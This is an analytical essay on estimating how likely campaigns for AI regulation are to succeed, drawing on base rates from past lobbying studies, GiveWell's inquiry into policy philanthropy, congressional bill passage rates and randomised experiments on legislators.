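# Estimating the tractability of AI governance from the record of past regulatory campaigns

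## What does it mean to estimate tractability from past campaigns?

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes both research and campaigning. A campaign is a deliberate, organised effort to obtain or block a stated change in public policy. Foundations and private donors pay for much of this work. For example, a group might ask a donor for two years' funding to work for a state law that would make AI companies submit their most capable models to outside safety tests. The donor can read the draft bill, interview the staff and find out which legislators like the idea, but will still lack an estimate of the chance that the work succeeds.

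One way to estimate the chance that a campaign for AI regulation will succeed is to count how often advocates won past campaigns for rules on tobacco, pesticides, air pollution and other issues.

### Tractability, base rates and the outside view

Tractability is the progress on a problem that one can expect from an added unit of effort or money. According to the EA Forum, the term comes from a framework for choosing between causes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed around 2013. The framework's other two factors are importance and neglectedness, meaning how little other people already spend on the problem. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours prefers the word "solvability". Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines this more sharply, as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the direct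 effort would solve. A one-in-ten chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. This matters for legislation, where a donor usually funds a chance of a large change. 80,000 Hours finds solvability harder to score than the other two factors in most cases, because it requires predicting what extra work would achieve rather than measuring what already exists. It accepts a good track record in a related area as evidence.

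A forecast from a track record uses a base rate, which is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. The set of past cases is called the reference class. Suppose a friend is about to open an independent restaurant. In *Only the Bad Die Young*, Luo and Stark (2014) used 20 years of government records on 81,000 full-service restaurants in the western United States and found that 17 percent of new independently owned ones failed in their first year, far fewer than the nine in ten of popular belief. Someone who knows nothing about the friend's cooking should start with a 17 percent estimate of the chance that the restaurant will fail in its first year.

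Whether that is encouraging depends on what the friend means by success. In the United States, 51.6 percent of new businesses reach their fifth year (Axios, 2025), and about a third reach their tenth (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating*, 2024). These figures cover all kinds of business, not only restaurants, but most of the drop between them comes from the longer period.

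A forecast made from the record of similar cases takes the outside view, while the inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how far apart the two can be. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and the members' written estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had needed, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert saw no reason to think this team was any better. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

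Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for forecasting the cost of railways and roads. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. The procedure guards against both honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration by people who want their project approved. A group asking for a grant is prone to both. But an AI governance donor lacks the hundreds of finished projects with known budgets that a cost forecaster has. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, which is a problem for anyone forecasting AI law.

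### What counts as success

If the governor signs the testing law, the group will celebrate, and no AI model will be any safer that afternoon. For the law to do what the donor hopes, legislators must first take up the issue. They must then adopt a measure, the step known as enactment. An agency has to enforce the measure, and it has to survive later legislatures and the courts. Finally, it has to reduce the harm that it was meant to reduce. Call these five events $A$ (agenda), $E$ (enactment), $F$ (enforcement), $L$ (the law lasts) and $H$ (harm falls). The chance of final success $S$, meaning that all five happen, is

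$$P(S) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A)\,P(F \mid A,E)\,P(L \mid A,E,F)\,P(H \mid A,E,F,L)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The stages need not be independent for this to hold, since each factor already takes the earlier stages as given. No factor can exceed one, so final success is never more likely than the weakest stage. The conditions also matter when someone fills in the formula from history. A researcher who counts how often bills became law once a legislature had seriously taken them up has estimated $P(E \mid A)$. A campaign that has yet to get anyone's attention must multiply that by $P(A)$.

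Grantmakers have used a shorter version. Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, split policy change into agenda-setting, adoption and implementation, and multiply a campaign's chances of clearing each remaining stage. They multiply because strength at one stage cannot always make up for weakness at another. A good policy, for example, is useless if government institutions are too ineffectual to carry it out. They rely on people's judgement to score the inputs from one to five, and describe the formula as a decision-making aid, not a scientific truth.

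Most studies of policy success count only enactment, because a vote has a date and a public record, while a fall in harm may take years to appear and longer to measure. Counting enactments misses whether a reform lasts. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, compare three American reforms that would all count as successes by this measure. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide lasted despite strong initial opposition, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone.

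Enforcement is not automatic either. Congress sometimes passes vague rules and leaves agencies to work out what they mean, and the affected parties then go to court. Teles made this point in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), adding that people were still fighting over the Clean Air amendments of the 1970s.

An enactment rate is therefore roughly a ceiling on the chance of final success, but the product of the five factors describes only one route, and campaigns sometimes make partial or indirect gains by others. The Equal Rights Amendment never made it into the US Constitution, yet by Teles and Schmitt's account the push for it led to changes through the courts that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. A law can also change behaviour without much enforcement. Teles told GiveWell that staff in companies and universities who favour stronger regulation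 have an incentive to advise that a law is stricter than it is, and gave the Americans with Disabilities Act as an example.

### Three quantities that pass for a success rate

Even people who agree to count enactments can mean several things by "success rate". The simplest is the number of bills passed divided by the number introduced, including those that no organised group is pushing.

The share of campaigns that achieve their goal can be far higher or lower than the share of bills that pass. Many campaigns defend the status quo, meaning the policy already in force or the absence of any rule, and they win whenever a bill to change it dies. If nine bills in ten fail, a lobby that opposes all ten wins nine times, partly because the passage rate is so low.

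Neither number gives the donor what the grant is supposed to buy, which is counterfactual impact: the difference between the chance of the outcome with the campaign and the chance without it. With $C$ for the campaign,

$$\Delta = P(S \mid C) - P(S \mid \text{not } C)$$

A group that backs only changes which are about to happen anyway can win nearly every time with a $\Delta$ close to zero. Another group may lose most of its fights and still be the better investment. The Western Energy Project, which campaigned to limit oil shale leasing on public land, used the method of Barkhorn and colleagues to estimate its own $\Delta$. It put the chance of success at about one in five without its involvement and one in two with it, a gain of 30 percentage points. Had the campaign won, a tally would have recorded one full victory, although by the group's own reckoning there was a fair chance of the same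 result without it. (The estimate is the campaign's scoring of itself, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is poor evidence that the campaign had any such effect.)

If other people would pay for the campaign anyway, the relevant difference for a donor is between what the campaign would achieve with and without the extra grant. Dividing that difference by the size of the grant gives the tractability of this goal.

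A high chance of passage can therefore be a reason not to fund a campaign. In June 2013 Teles expected Congress to pass an immigration bill within a year or two, so he advised GiveWell not to invest much in lobbying for it. Schmitt also thought more money would do little at that point, because the effort was already in its end game, according to GiveWell's *Two conversations with Mark Schmitt on May 22 and June 14, 2013* (2013). Both recommended looking at what would follow the bill's passage. The Senate passed a bill that month, but the House never voted on it. Teles had admitted to knowing less about immigration than about other topics, and one wrong forecast proves little, but it shows how an inside view of a single bill can influence a funding decision.

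### GiveWell's search for a track record

GiveWell was collecting these opinions because its GiveWell Labs project, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund policy work at all. In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky asked "with what probability, and on what time frame" a donor could reasonably expect to have an impact on policy. He gave his answer in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, published on the GiveWell blog on 6 November 2013. It counted as a success any case in which philanthropy caused a change in policy, whether or not the change did any good.

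Karnofsky consulted Teles (for about seven hours), Schmitt, and Frank Baumgartner, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina who had co-written a book on lobbying. Karnofsky found case studies, but no systematic study of a large number of philanthropic efforts. Baumgartner knew of no rigorous attempt to measure how often philanthropists succeed. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Frank Baumgartner on 05/03/13* (2013), he explained that no scholar had a list of what the foundations had been trying to achieve. Without that list, no one can calculate a success rate. He thought graduate students might be able to do the count for a sample of large foundations as part of their theses. The closest evidence he could point to was a study of a single business lobby, the US Chamber of Commerce, which had won on about half of its top priorities.

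Success stories were plentiful. GiveWell Labs had earlier reviewed a casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation initiatives and complained, in a review that Open Philanthropy republished, that the book had no failures in it. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases in a count differ systematically from those outside it. A hundred successes are compatible with a success rate of 90 percent or 1 percent. The stories can also overstate philanthropy's role. In the first full case study GiveWell received, on a health care programme for homeless people, philanthropy still got significant credit, but less than in the short version that had made the programme famous.

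Karnofsky's best worked example shows how much a campaign's estimated cost-effectiveness depends on the credit its funder deserves. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million on a programme to reduce tobacco use that began in 1991. Its own evaluation estimated the reduction in smokers at between 5.3 and 14.2 million. At 10 million, and with full credit to the foundation, the cost would be $70 per person who stopped smoking, which would compare favourably with GiveWell's top charity at the time. Karnofsky had not vetted the figures and offered them only to show what claims of this kind imply. If the foundation deserved a tenth of the credit, the cost would be $700 per person.

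Schmitt doubted that a count would have helped much. Schmitt told GiveWell that most efforts fail and that many players try to take credit when one succeeds, so win-loss records are a poor guide to who is effective. Teles and Schmitt add that opponents learn and tactics stop working, and that what worked in the loosely organised Congress of 1986 would make little sense in a polarised one. They argue that donors should judge organisations by their ability to adapt, and judge a whole portfolio of grants over many years. Barkhorn and colleagues reply that unaided judgement is weak in this setting, because experts develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to learn from. For example, an advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign will tend to favour publicity in every campaign.

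The objection is a good reason not to rank advocates by win rate, but a weaker reason not to use a win rate to decide how much to expect from policy work in general. Teles and Schmitt rely on such a rate themselves when they write that "an overwhelming percentage" of efforts to change the agenda get no real traction, though they give no count to support it.

Karnofsky was still optimistic because money seems to go further in policy. Global health aid came to roughly $30 billion a year, and the US National Institutes of Health spent about as much on research, while all lobbying in the United States cost about $3 billion. A philanthropist who spent $1 billion a year on policy would outspend the country's top 18 think tanks combined. Karnofsky called this a rough heuristic and acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair. It is an argument about neglectedness more than tractability. It shows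 that a donor can become a major spender cheaply, but not how often major spenders get the policies they want in a field that Karnofsky had described as inherently adversarial.

Two weeks later, *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2013) still listed the track record among its open questions, but set out plans to investigate particular issues anyway. The organisation later funded policy work, which Open Philanthropy's *U.S. Policy* describes as "high-risk and high-reward", with political openings that are hard to predict.

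## How often do campaigns change policy?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each and found that federal policy did not change on 58 of them. When GiveWell asked Frank Baumgartner how often philanthropists succeed, he had no figure to offer.

Other estimates of success rates range from under 2 percent for bills in the US Congress to 49 percent for the goals of a network of education campaigners, mainly because they measure different things.

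### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues that interest groups were working on, including issues that nobody else in Washington had noticed. No list of such issues exists, but federal law requires organisations that lobby to file reports on each area they lobby in. The researchers sampled organisations from these reports, which made the most active ones the most likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist on each organisation's staff which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, going by the last email or phone call, and used that issue as the case.

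They did the fieldwork between 1999 and 2002, during the last two years of the Clinton administration and the first two of George W. Bush's. They asked each interviewee who else was involved, then tried to interview someone from every side. They conducted 315 interviews, according to Baumgartner's lecture *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008). The issues ranged from permanent normal trade relations with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. On average, members of Congress had introduced nine bills and held three hearings on each issue, but six issues had no bill, 35 had no hearing, and ten had no news coverage.

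The sample includes many causes that had not yet received much attention, so the results already reflect some of the difficulty of reaching the agenda. They do not reflect all of it, because every issue had the backing of at least one organisation with a Washington lobbyist, and the sampling favoured issues that many organisations cared about. The researchers also think they may have undercounted fights that take place only in the courts or inside agencies. All 98 issues concerned an existing policy, which makes the study weaker evidence for a field like AI safety testing, where there may be no earlier programme to amend.

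At the end of the two-year Congress in which the researchers first came across each issue, policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 17. After the next Congress, the counts were 58 unchanged, 13 modest and 27 significant. That makes 40 changes in four years, or 41 percent. (Baumgartner's lecture gives 42 percent, but the table in it has the same 40 issues.)

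A modest change was usually a compromise. For example, health professionals who wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants instead got 22 federal grants to states, each worth roughly $150,000. The researchers called a change significant if it was likely to have a large impact on the people it was aimed at. When such a change happened, its advocates tended to get most or all of what they wanted. One example was the new prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

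Two thirds of the changes were significant. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this by comparing policy to a heavy object on a sticky surface, which stays put under moderate pressure and then jerks forward. The social workers' case shows what happens when the pressure is too weak. In 1997 a congressional staff member copied an old list of professions into a budget bill, accidentally leaving out clinical social workers, who lost separate Medicare payments for their work in nursing homes. They asked Congress to correct the mistake and met little active opposition, but the issue was tedious, cost money and affected a single profession, and Congress did nothing. An issue with enough support to displace everything else on the agenda often has enough for more than a small adjustment. Only 13 of the 98 issues stood at a modest change after four years, which matters for a campaign that expects to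 settle for half of what it wants.

Even a significant policy change might have little effect. The researchers count the Bush administration's 2002 approval of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository in Nevada as a significant change, but in 2008 Harry Reid, the Nevada senator who led the Senate majority, was still campaigning to keep it from opening. Environmentalists had a shorter-lived success in 1997, when the Interior Department limited mines to one ore-processing site per mineral claim. The mining industry tried to get Congress to undo the policy but won an exemption for only one mine. After Bush took office, his appointees rescinded the policy.

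### Issues, sides and campaigns

The 41 percent is easily misread as the chance that a campaign succeeds. According to the synopsis of Baumgartner and colleagues' book, 60 percent of recent lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. In *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, a reply to a newspaper headline about the book, Drutman (2010) inferred that lobbyists had succeeded 40 percent of the time, an "astonishing success rate" to anyone who knows how hard it is to get things done in Washington.

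Both readings treat an issue as if it were a campaign. The 98 issues had 214 sides, where a side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together. Of these, 130 wanted some change and 84 wanted to keep the policy as it was. On 22 issues, several sides wanted different changes and worked against each other. If exactly one side got its way on each of the 40 issues where policy changed, 40 of the 130 sides that sought change succeeded, or 31 percent.

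That is a rough calculation, since two sides can each get part of what they want. A statistical model in the book gives similar results. A typical side seeking change had an estimated 24 percent chance of getting it within two years if the president's administration was not defending the existing policy. A typical side defending the status quo had an estimated 88 percent chance of success if the administration was not pushing for change. Each side had about ten major participants on average, so an organisation that funds a campaign is usually one of several contributors, and the side's success rate does not measure that organisation's own effect.

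A few of the study's cases more closely resemble a group taking on the technology industry. On 16 issues, businesses alone faced a coalition of citizen groups with either unions or professional associations. Businesses won nine and the coalitions won seven. A win could mean blocking a change as well as getting one, so the seven wins don't measure how often citizen groups obtain new rules.

The four years do not start when the lobbying starts. On 67 of the 98 issues, advocates were active before the study began, and on 87 they continued after the first two-year period. Both were true on 62 issues, so lobbying on those lasted at least six years. The 41 percent is therefore the chance that policy will change during a particular four years on an issue someone is already working on. A campaign that starts with no allies and no bill would presumably do worse in its first four years.

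A campaign that lasts longer than four years might do better. The number of unchanged issues fell by about 15 percent between the second year and the fourth, from 68 to 58. At that rate, about half of the issues would have changed after six years and 57 percent after eight. Drutman also guessed that a longer study might have found a rate above 50 percent. But the issues that are easiest to move probably move first, and for many of these issues a new president took office partway through, so there is no strong reason to expect a steady rate. The 20-year record would settle the question, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still the winners, but their abstract gives no results.

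### A campaign network that keeps score

Scholars had no list of foundations' goals to count from, but the advocacy organisation 50CAN has kept one for its own campaigns. 50CAN is a network of state and local groups in the United States that campaigns for changes to schools, such as more choice for families or a fairer funding formula. Before each campaign, the local team must state its goal and which outcome it would count as a win. Each year, the national staff review the campaign and record a win, a loss or some progress.

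Magee (2020) reports in *Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money* that 50CAN's teams pursued 274 goals in 17 states between 2011 and 2019 and won 134 of them, or 49 percent.

The list includes failures, which makes it more useful than a book of success stories. Florida and Virginia had no wins, while three other states won at least 70 percent of the time. Still, 50CAN's own staff decided what counted as a win, and Magee, its founder and chief executive, describes no outside check on the scores. Writing down the target in advance limits how generous the scorers can be, but leaves them some room. In 2011 the Minnesota team set out to expand access to good preschools through a quality rating system and more money for families. It got a four-star rating system and $49 million for scholarships, which the staff counted as a win. In Magee's account, the goal named no sum, so it is hard to know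 whether $20 million would also have counted.

The teams achieved small goals much more often than large ones. They achieved 56 percent of their small goals, such as free Advanced Placement exams for low-income students, 49 percent of medium ones, such as more money for school buildings, and 22 percent of large ones, such as a comprehensive reform of a state's school funding system. For a campaign to get a state to set up a new system of AI oversight, 22 percent is probably the right starting estimate.

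The campaigns that won took 1.6 years on average. This average leaves out goals that teams lost or were still pursuing, so it would be a mistake to tell a donor that a campaign of this kind takes 1.6 years.

Magee's accounts also allow an estimate of the cost per win, which few other sources do. The average cost per goal was $165,519, or about $340,000 per win at a 49 percent win rate. In Magee's own breakdown, state or city operations with annual budgets under $350,000 spent $219,397 per win, while those with budgets over $750,000 spent $390,377 but won more often. These sums are small compared with a state education budget. But the estimates attribute every win entirely to 50CAN, and because they are averages, they do not show how many more wins another $100,000 would produce.

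### Bills in Congress

Baumgartner and colleagues put a typical two-year Congress at close to 8,000 bills and about 400 laws, a passage rate of 5 percent. These figures are rounded, and the two Congresses in which the team did its fieldwork passed 580 and 377 public laws, according to Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024).

The rate is now much lower. *US Congress Legislature*, from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, counts 19,315 measures introduced in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) and 275 completed, or 1.4 percent. (The National Archives' official list, *118th Congress*, ends at law number 274.) LegiScan's total includes resolutions that only state an opinion or deal with Congress's own business and can never become law. The Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) separates these out for 2024, when 5,937 of the 7,121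 measures introduced, or 83 percent, were bills or joint resolutions, the two forms that can become law. If the share was the same in 2023, about 1.7 percent of the measures that could have become law did so.

The present Congress looks even less productive so far, with 140 of 19,835 measures completed by 12 November 2026. It has until early January, though, and Congress leaves much of its work to the end. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) counted 106 laws from the 118th Congress by late October 2024, and more than 60 percent of that Congress's laws came after that count.

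The success rate for bills, about one in sixty, understates the chances of a proposal with a serious campaign behind it. A bill takes little effort to introduce, and the same idea can appear in many of them. For instance, farm-state legislators who wanted to open trade with Cuba reintroduced their bill in each Congress from 2001 and never came close to passing it. Each of these attempts counts as a separate failure, even though they were all part of one campaign.

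The contents of a failed bill can still become law as part of another bill. James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Utah, told PolitiFact that some laws collect dozens of proposals that were once separate bills. The average public law grew from 14 pages in 2003–2004 to 24 pages in 2021–2022, according to Brookings. Roll Call reports that the number of laws per Congress fell from around 828 in the 1950s to 355 across the five Congresses up to 2022, but that the total number of pages enacted was high in recent years until the 118th Congress. Some of the fall in the passage rate therefore comes from Congress combining proposals into larger laws, and does not mean that advocates have become three times less likely to win since 2000.

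Bills pass one chamber much more often than they become law. In 2021–2022 the House of Representatives passed 887 of the 9,806 bills and joint resolutions introduced there, or 9 percent, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024). An advocacy group that counts House passage as a victory will report a much higher success rate than one that counts only bills signed into law.

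### Why the rates differ so much

| Source and period | Sample | Time allowed | Success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegiScan, 2023–2024 | 19,315 measures in Congress | Up to 2 years | Completed | 1.4% (about 1.7% of those that could become law) |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, typical Congress | About 8,000 bills | Up to 2 years | Becomes law | About 5% |
| Brookings, 2021–2022 | 9,806 House bills and joint resolutions | Up to 2 years | Passes the House | 9% |
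| Baumgartner and colleagues, from 1999–2002 | 98 lobbying issues | About 2 years | Any policy change | 31% |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, from 1999–2002 | The same 98 issues | About 4 years | Any policy change | 41% |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, from 1999–2002 | The same 98 issues | About 4 years | Significant policy change | 28% |
| Magee, 2011–2019 | 274 state education goals | No fixed limit | Goal met, as scored by 50CAN | 49% |
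| Magee, 2011–2019 | Large goals only | No fixed limit | Goal met, as scored by 50CAN | 22% |

The widest gap in the table, between bills and issues, is mostly a matter of units. The 98 issues had about nine bills each, or some 880 in total. Suppose that each of the 40 policy changes took exactly one successful bill. Then 4.5 percent of the bills passed, which is close to the 5 percent that Baumgartner and colleagues give for all bills. The same events yield a success rate of 41 percent or 4.5 percent, depending on whether one counts the issues or the bills. (In practice some of the changes came from agencies or from the president and needed no bill, so the share of bills that passed was probably lower still.)

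Time explains less of the difference. A bill dies at the end of its Congress, while an issue or a goal can carry over to the next one, but two extra years raised the rate for the 98 issues by only ten percentage points.

The size of the changes explains much of the gap between the results for the 98 issues and the 50CAN campaigns. 50CAN won about half of its goals, but many of these were small. It won 22 percent of its large goals, while 28 percent of the 98 issues ended in a large change, whatever the advocates had asked for, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. It is also unclear whether ambition always lowers the odds. Baumgartner and colleagues found policy change equally likely whether or not a proposal would alter the scope or regulatory authority of the federal government. Still, the two studies used very different methods, one on federal lobbying and the other on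 state school campaigns, and both put the rate of major change at roughly one in four. This agreement is some reason to trust that rate more than either headline figure.

The success rate also depends on how many hopeless ideas the sample includes. Many earlier studies of lobbying covered only issues that had reached a vote of a full chamber of Congress. Of the 98 issues, 51 got that far. If all 40 changes had come from those 51, a study limited to them would have reported a success rate of 78 percent. That is an upper limit, because some of the changes needed no vote, but it shows how much excluding issues that never reached a vote can inflate the success rate. 50CAN's figure has a milder version of the same problem, because its local leaders choose their own goals, and a leader who wants a good score has a reason to leave out goals that look unwinnable.

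Scholars who start from other lists face similar choices. Martin Gilens studied policies that pollsters had asked the public about, which probably excludes obscure ones such as payments to clinical social workers. Paul Burstein sampled proposals in Congress at random, so his sample can include obscure ones. William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups. A group can press several demands over many years, so the share of groups that win something could be much higher than the share of demands that succeed.

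The donor considering the campaign for an AI testing law can use these filters to choose between the rates. If the idea exists only as a draft that one legislator has agreed to introduce, the record of bills is the better guide, although its 1.7 percent rate comes from Congress and this bill would go to a state legislature. Once several organisations have staff working on the proposal and opponents have begun to hire lobbyists, it looks more like one of the 98 issues. Sixteen of those issues had only one side, often because potential opponents could see that the proposal would not advance, so a lack of opposition is not always a good sign.

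## How much of the success did the campaigns cause?

Suppose the donor decides that campaigns like the one for an AI testing law succeed about a quarter of the time. Some of those laws would have passed without a campaign, so a grant that pays for a whole campaign raises the chance of a law by less than 25 percentage points. Researchers' estimates of how much lobbying changes the chance that a measure passes range from about 0.05 to 13 percentage points.

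### Why a success rate is not an effect

Animal Ask, a research organisation that helps animal advocates choose campaigns, looked at pro-animal bills in Australia's federal parliament and one state parliament. Every bill the government introduced had passed, and every bill from other members had failed. A group that lobbied only for the government's bills would have had a perfect record even if its lobbying had no effect.

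Groups are also more likely to lobby when they expect to win. Imagine a legislature with 100 promising bills and 900 long shots. Without any campaigns, 48 of the promising bills and 18 of the long shots (2 percent) would pass. Advocates campaign for all 100 promising bills and ignore the rest, and 50 of the 100 pass. The pass rate is then 48 percentage points higher for bills with a campaign than for bills without one. But the campaigns produced only two extra laws, so they raised the pass rate of the promising bills by two percentage points.

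50CAN's education campaigns cost about $340,000 per win. If they raised the chance of success by only two percentage points, they cost $8.3 million per win they caused. The two-point figure is hypothetical, but their 49 percent win rate doesn't rule it out.

Groups choose which legislators to lobby as well as which bills. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, finds that members of Congress from more conservative districts hear more from conservative groups. Many of these members would presumably have voted as those groups wanted without being lobbied. In the paper's model of their votes, lobbying has a modest effect.

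Even a correct success rate describes only campaigns that somebody thought worth running. As Animal Ask points out, it may not apply to proposals with little or no precedent, and several ideas for governing AI have little or none.

### Why so many studies report 50 percent

Animal Ask wanted a figure for lobbying's effect to use in its own planning, so it searched for studies published since 2000 that estimate how often lobbying succeeds in democracies. It kept 16 of more than 4,500 search results. Fourteen were observational: the researchers recorded who lobbied and what happened, but didn't control who lobbied. These 14 covered settings as varied as American social programmes, Swiss energy policy and Dutch coalition talks, yet their success rates clustered narrowly around 50 percent.

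Animal Ask found this strange. Its tentative explanation is that most contests have a winner and a loser, and the studies count both. If 100 contests have two sides each, 100 of the 200 sides win, so the success rate is 50 percent whether lobbying decides every contest or none. The 98 Washington issues come close to this pattern. With one winner per issue, 98 of the 214 sides would have won, or 46 percent.

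Animal Ask thought of the explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all the studies equally well. In two of them, groups reported their own success. A Danish study counted a group as successful if the final bill accommodated any of its wishes, so two opposing groups could both succeed. The explanation also can't account for 50CAN's 49 percent, because 50CAN's list contains only its own goals.

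Estimates that would be the same even if lobbying had no effect are no use for predicting what a campaign will achieve. Animal Ask advises against using these estimates in models of lobbying, and it left them out of its report so that readers would not rely on them. It prefers expert judgement and panels of skilled forecasters.

### Experiments on legislators

An experiment can avoid selection bias by randomly choosing which legislators a campaign contacts. Only two of the 16 studies were experiments, and one of those had no control group. When asked how they would respond to an imaginary email, about a third of the legislators in that study said they would vote for the bill. The email's effect is unknown because the study did not measure how many would have voted for the bill anyway.

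Daniel Bergan ran the other experiment with an anti-smoking coalition in New Hampshire, which was campaigning for a bill to make workplaces smoke-free. The coalition's emails went to 72 randomly chosen state legislators, while 71 others served as a control group. According to Animal Ask, 50 percent of the email group voted to pass the bill, compared with 42 percent of the control group. In another vote, on whether to table the bill, which would have killed it, 62 percent of the email group and 48 percent of the control group voted against tabling.

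These are large effects for a few emails, but the groups were small. If the emails had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least eight points about a third of the time. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the value of contacting legislators, gives Bergan's estimate as 20 points from about three emails per legislator. That is larger than either raw gap, presumably because of statistical adjustments.

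The experiment cannot show whether the emails changed the chance of a law passing. Eight points among 72 legislators is about six votes, which change the result only if the vote is that close. Both groups were also voting on the same bill, so there was no vote without the emails to show whether the bill would have failed. To measure an effect on laws this way, researchers would have to randomise campaigns across many bills. The experiment also covered only one bill in one small state, New Hampshire, where each legislator represents about 3,000 people.

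Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls in Michigan. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators who got at least one call from a constituent were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Some legislators got 22 calls and others got 33 or 65. There was no sign that the extra calls helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

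*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of one vote, by combining cautious estimates of these effects with data on how close votes in Congress tend to be. Its median estimate is 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, or about $440,000 and $58 million if one puts a price on the volunteers' time. The figure for Congress is little more than a guess, because it is the Michigan figure scaled up by population and then doubled to account for the greater attention Congress gets.

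Lobbyists did worse than constituents. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) describes four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues visited legislators' offices to brief them on randomly selected bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of bills when a briefing was planned and 16.3 percent when none was. In a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent research to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Hardly any did, and legislators who received the research were no more likely to tweet than those who did not receive it.

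The southern experiment had a second arm, in which a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. They cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information works when it comes from a source that legislators trust. But by chance, the staff member's briefings included a disproportionate share of two bills that were already popular. After adjustment the effect shrinks to four points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is weak evidence of any effect. (An earlier experiment with the same staff member found a clearer one.)

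The null results don't show that lobbyists are useless. The margin of error on the veterans' bills allows for a benefit of almost three points, so an effect as small as the one in the imaginary legislature would have gone unnoticed. All the bills had been written before the experiments began, so the experiments couldn't measure influence on drafting. The northern experiments also left out party leaders or holders of key posts, in one case because the lobbyist insisted on contacting the leaders regardless. Lobbyists may have most of their influence on these people.

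Camp and colleagues cite other experiments with mixed results. Yan found that a call from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' aides could change the legislators' public positions, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner.

### From votes to laws

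Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, observe that few studies connect lobbying to what finally happens to a bill. One reason is that few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on which bills.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, connected lobbying to policy outcomes for energy policy in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. Kang tracked 538 separate policies rather than whole bills, and 45 of them (8.4 percent) became law. The lobbying came from four industry coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

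| Who lobbied on the policy | Share of the 538 policies | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 14.5% | 0% |
| Supporters only | 41.8% | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 31.0% | 13.8% |

Both sides probably lobby when a policy already has a real chance of becoming law. That would explain why the enactment rate rises from zero to 8.4 percent when there is lobbying for a policy, and rises further when there is also some opposition. In Kang's model, which accounts for each policy's initial prospects, lobbying changes the chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points.

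Companies report their total spending on lobbying but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang therefore assumes that each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. He then estimates which effects of spending, and which values of the policies to the coalitions, best reproduce the spending and enactments in the data. By these estimates, spending $3 million in support of a policy raises its chance of enactment by at most 0.05 percentage points. Spending the same sum in opposition can lower the chance by about 1.2 points, although the margin of error on that figure includes zero. Lobbying is still profitable, with an estimated average return of 137 to 152 percent, because the average policy is worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

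The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies spend the most profitable amount on lobbying. If they spend less, the model probably underestimates the effect of lobbying. The model also predicts that 5.4 percent of the policies that nobody lobbied on would become law, but none did, so it may attribute too many enactments to the policies' initial prospects. Kang warns against applying the estimates to other issues.

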